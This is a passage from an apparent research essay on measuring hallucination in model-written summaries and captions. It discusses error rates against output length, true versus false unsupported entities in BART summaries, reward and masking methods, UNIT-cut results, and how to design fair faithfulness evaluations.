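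If the number of claims grows in proportion to length, the extra 400 words were still about 89.5% correct. That might be acceptable to someone who wants a full biography but not to someone preparing a medical summary. These results are also about factuality, and a summariser working from a long article has more to draw on, so it should run out of material later.

Training can change how quickly errors accumulate. In *Self-Consistency as a Free Lunch* (2025), hallucination still increased with length after preference training, but much more slowly. A trained version of the image model LLaVA-NeXT had a lower hallucination rate at 80% of its maximum length than the original had at 40%, while covering a comparable share of the objects.

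*EVA-Cap* (2026) reports that a reward for complete descriptions of videos produced more detailed captions without increasing hallucinations per 1,000 tokens, which went from 8.2 to 8.1. Adding a reward for precision shortened the captions from 748 tokens to 625 and raised the share of events they missed from 19.0% to 20.9%. The captions contained fewer hallucinations in total, but the rate per 1,000 tokens rose to 8.9.

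Short captions can also be as informative as long ones. *A Glance Is All You Need* (2026) gives an example in which a 106-word caption contained the answers to the same 18 of 24 questions about a picture as a 300-word one. The shorter caption's precision was 100%, compared with 89.7% for the longer one, which included speculation that the figures in the picture symbolised unity and balance. The example was chosen to illustrate the method, but it shows why a test should measure a caption's content instead of its length.

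A given model tends to make more errors as it adds detail, but the number of errors per added detail is not fixed. In the InstructBLIP experiment, too, a reward for both precision and recall cut hallucination with almost no loss of recall. That result comes from a single training run, and the reward used the same kind of object annotations as the test.

### When the unsupported detail is true

Recall of the source doesn't measure the loss of unsupported details, which may be true and useful. In *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization*, Cao, Dong and Cheung examined 2,838 names, places, dates and numbers in 800 BART summaries of XSum articles. The source article supported 67.7%. Another 15.5% were absent from the article but true, and 14.8% were absent and either false or impossible to confirm online. The rest misrepresented something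 in the article.

About half of the added entities were therefore true, whereas Maynez and colleagues found that only about one in nine hallucinated summaries was factual. The two results are compatible because a summary with one true addition and one false one is not factual as a whole, and because the models differed.

One article refers only to "Mr Juncker", and BART's summary calls him "European Commission President Jean-Claude Juncker". The addition helps a reader who doesn't know the name, but masking would remove such titles from the training targets along with invented ages.

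Masking could also remove the knowledge itself. Cao and colleagues compared a model trained on XSum with one trained on CNN/DailyMail, and found many true additions to which only the XSum model gave a high probability. The added entities appeared an average of 2.19 times in the ten most similar XSum training examples, but only 0.77 times in the ten most similar from CNN/DailyMail. The XSum model had apparently learned many of these facts from the same references that taught it to add unsupported content.

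The alternative is to penalise only the false additions. A classifier estimates whether an entity is true, using the entity's probability with and without the article and whether the article mentions it. During training, a false entity in a reference gets a reward of −2 or −4, and every other token gets a small positive reward. The weight on each token depends on the sum of the rewards from that token on, so a penalty for "71" also reaches "aged" before it. This avoids one weakness of masking, but the penalty also reaches supported words earlier in the sentence.

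| Training | Entities absent from article | True additions | Link-detector score | ROUGE-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 42.0% | 21.4% | 34.6 | 45.1 |
| Loss truncation, dropping 70% | 40.6% | 20.7% | 38.8 | 42.7 |
| Penalty of 2 | 37.2% | 24.0% | 37.3 | 44.6 |
| Penalty of 4 | 32.8% | 22.4% | 40.8 | 43.0 |

With either penalty, the summaries added fewer entities overall but slightly more true ones. The count of true additions is weak evidence because it comes from the classifier that set the rewards. In annotated summaries, that classifier found only 56% of the false additions, and 29% of the entities it labelled false were not false. On the link-detector score, which comes from Goyal and Durrett's separate detector, the larger penalty beat loss truncation at a similar ROUGE.

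Whether removing a true addition counts as a loss depends on the summary's purpose. A news reader probably benefits from Juncker's title, but a lawyer who needs to know what a document says does not want facts from elsewhere, even correct ones, because each would need a separate check. True additions can also go out of date. Juncker left office in 2019, so a model that learned his title from older articles would be wrong to add it to a new one. Only about half of the entities BART added to its summaries were true.

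### Informativeness that ignores truth

A measure of informativeness can also overstate how much information was lost. *Balancing Truthfulness and Informativeness with Uncertainty-Aware Instruction Fine-Tuning* (Wu, Ni and colleagues, 2025) introduced UNIT-cut, which Becker and colleagues later compared with their own methods. Wu and colleagues used UNIT-cut to remove the most uncertain quarter of the claims in human-written answers.

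They tested the fine-tuned models on biographies and on WildHalu. Truthfulness is the percentage of claims that a fact-checking system confirmed. For informativeness, GPT-4o compared each answer with one from a reference model, and the score is the percentage of wins plus half the percentage of ties. These are the results with all of LFRQA, a collection of long answers, as training data:

| Model and test | Truthfulness, ordinary | Truthfulness, UNIT-cut | Informativeness, ordinary | Informativeness, UNIT-cut |
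|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, biographies | 50.2 | 70.5 | 15.6 | 10.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, WildHalu | 73.8 | 88.9 | 18.8 | 10.5 |
| Qwen2.5 14B, biographies | 49.6 | 54.4 | 47.5 | 39.7 |
| Qwen2.5 14B, WildHalu | 80.6 | 83.1 | 39.9 | 45.2 |

UNIT-cut raised truthfulness in all 32 comparisons across the training data mixtures. Informativeness fell in all 16 comparisons for Llama but rose in 11 of 16 for Qwen, so truthfulness can increase without a loss of informativeness.

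GPT-4o had instructions to ignore whether the answers were true, so an invented birthplace counts as making a biography more informative, and deleting it counts as a loss. In the opening example, model A would probably beat model B even if five of A's ten claims were false. The drop for Llama therefore includes both lost facts and removed errors. Becker and colleagues directly counted the supported claims of a different model and found that UNIT-cut lost almost none in biographies.

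Wu and colleagues also tried keeping the full answer and training the model to list its uncertain claims at the end. This did not significantly change truthfulness or informativeness, but the list was poor at identifying errors. Its balanced accuracy, the average of the share of false claims it flagged and the share of true claims it left unflagged, was between 49% and 55%. Random flagging would score 50%.

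### What a fair test measures

To measure recall of source content, researchers can list the facts in each article that a summary could usefully convey, before they see any model's output. They can then count how many of those facts each summary includes, with a refusal scoring zero. They also need separate counts of supported and unsupported claims, because the percentage of claims that are supported can rise even when both counts fall. BALTO's informativeness score can't replace these counts, since it gives the same credit to supported and unsupported claims. If true background information is welcome, it needs its own count, checked against evidence outside the article.

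An evaluation should report output length alongside recall, and include results for an ordinary model that stops early enough to match the trained model's recall. If the two models then make equally many errors, a change to the stop token could have achieved the same result as the new training. If recall is the same but one model uses fewer words, its output is simply more concise.

Researchers should make a similar comparison for abstractiveness. Coverage measures how many words a summary copies from its source, and a control model trained on references with more copying shows how much faithfulness copying alone would add. Researchers should use this control together with the one for recall, because a model could both copy more and omit more.

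The judge of faithfulness must be independent of the detector that set the weights, but using a different automatic judge is not enough. Ladhak and colleagues found that three automatic faithfulness metrics gave higher scores to models that copied more, so researchers should compare a judge's ratings with people's on reworded summaries as well as copied ones. They also need a large sample. When about 87% of summaries are faithful, reliably detecting a difference of three percentage points takes roughly 2,000 articles per model with one judgement each, unless the judges compare the models' summaries of the same articles.
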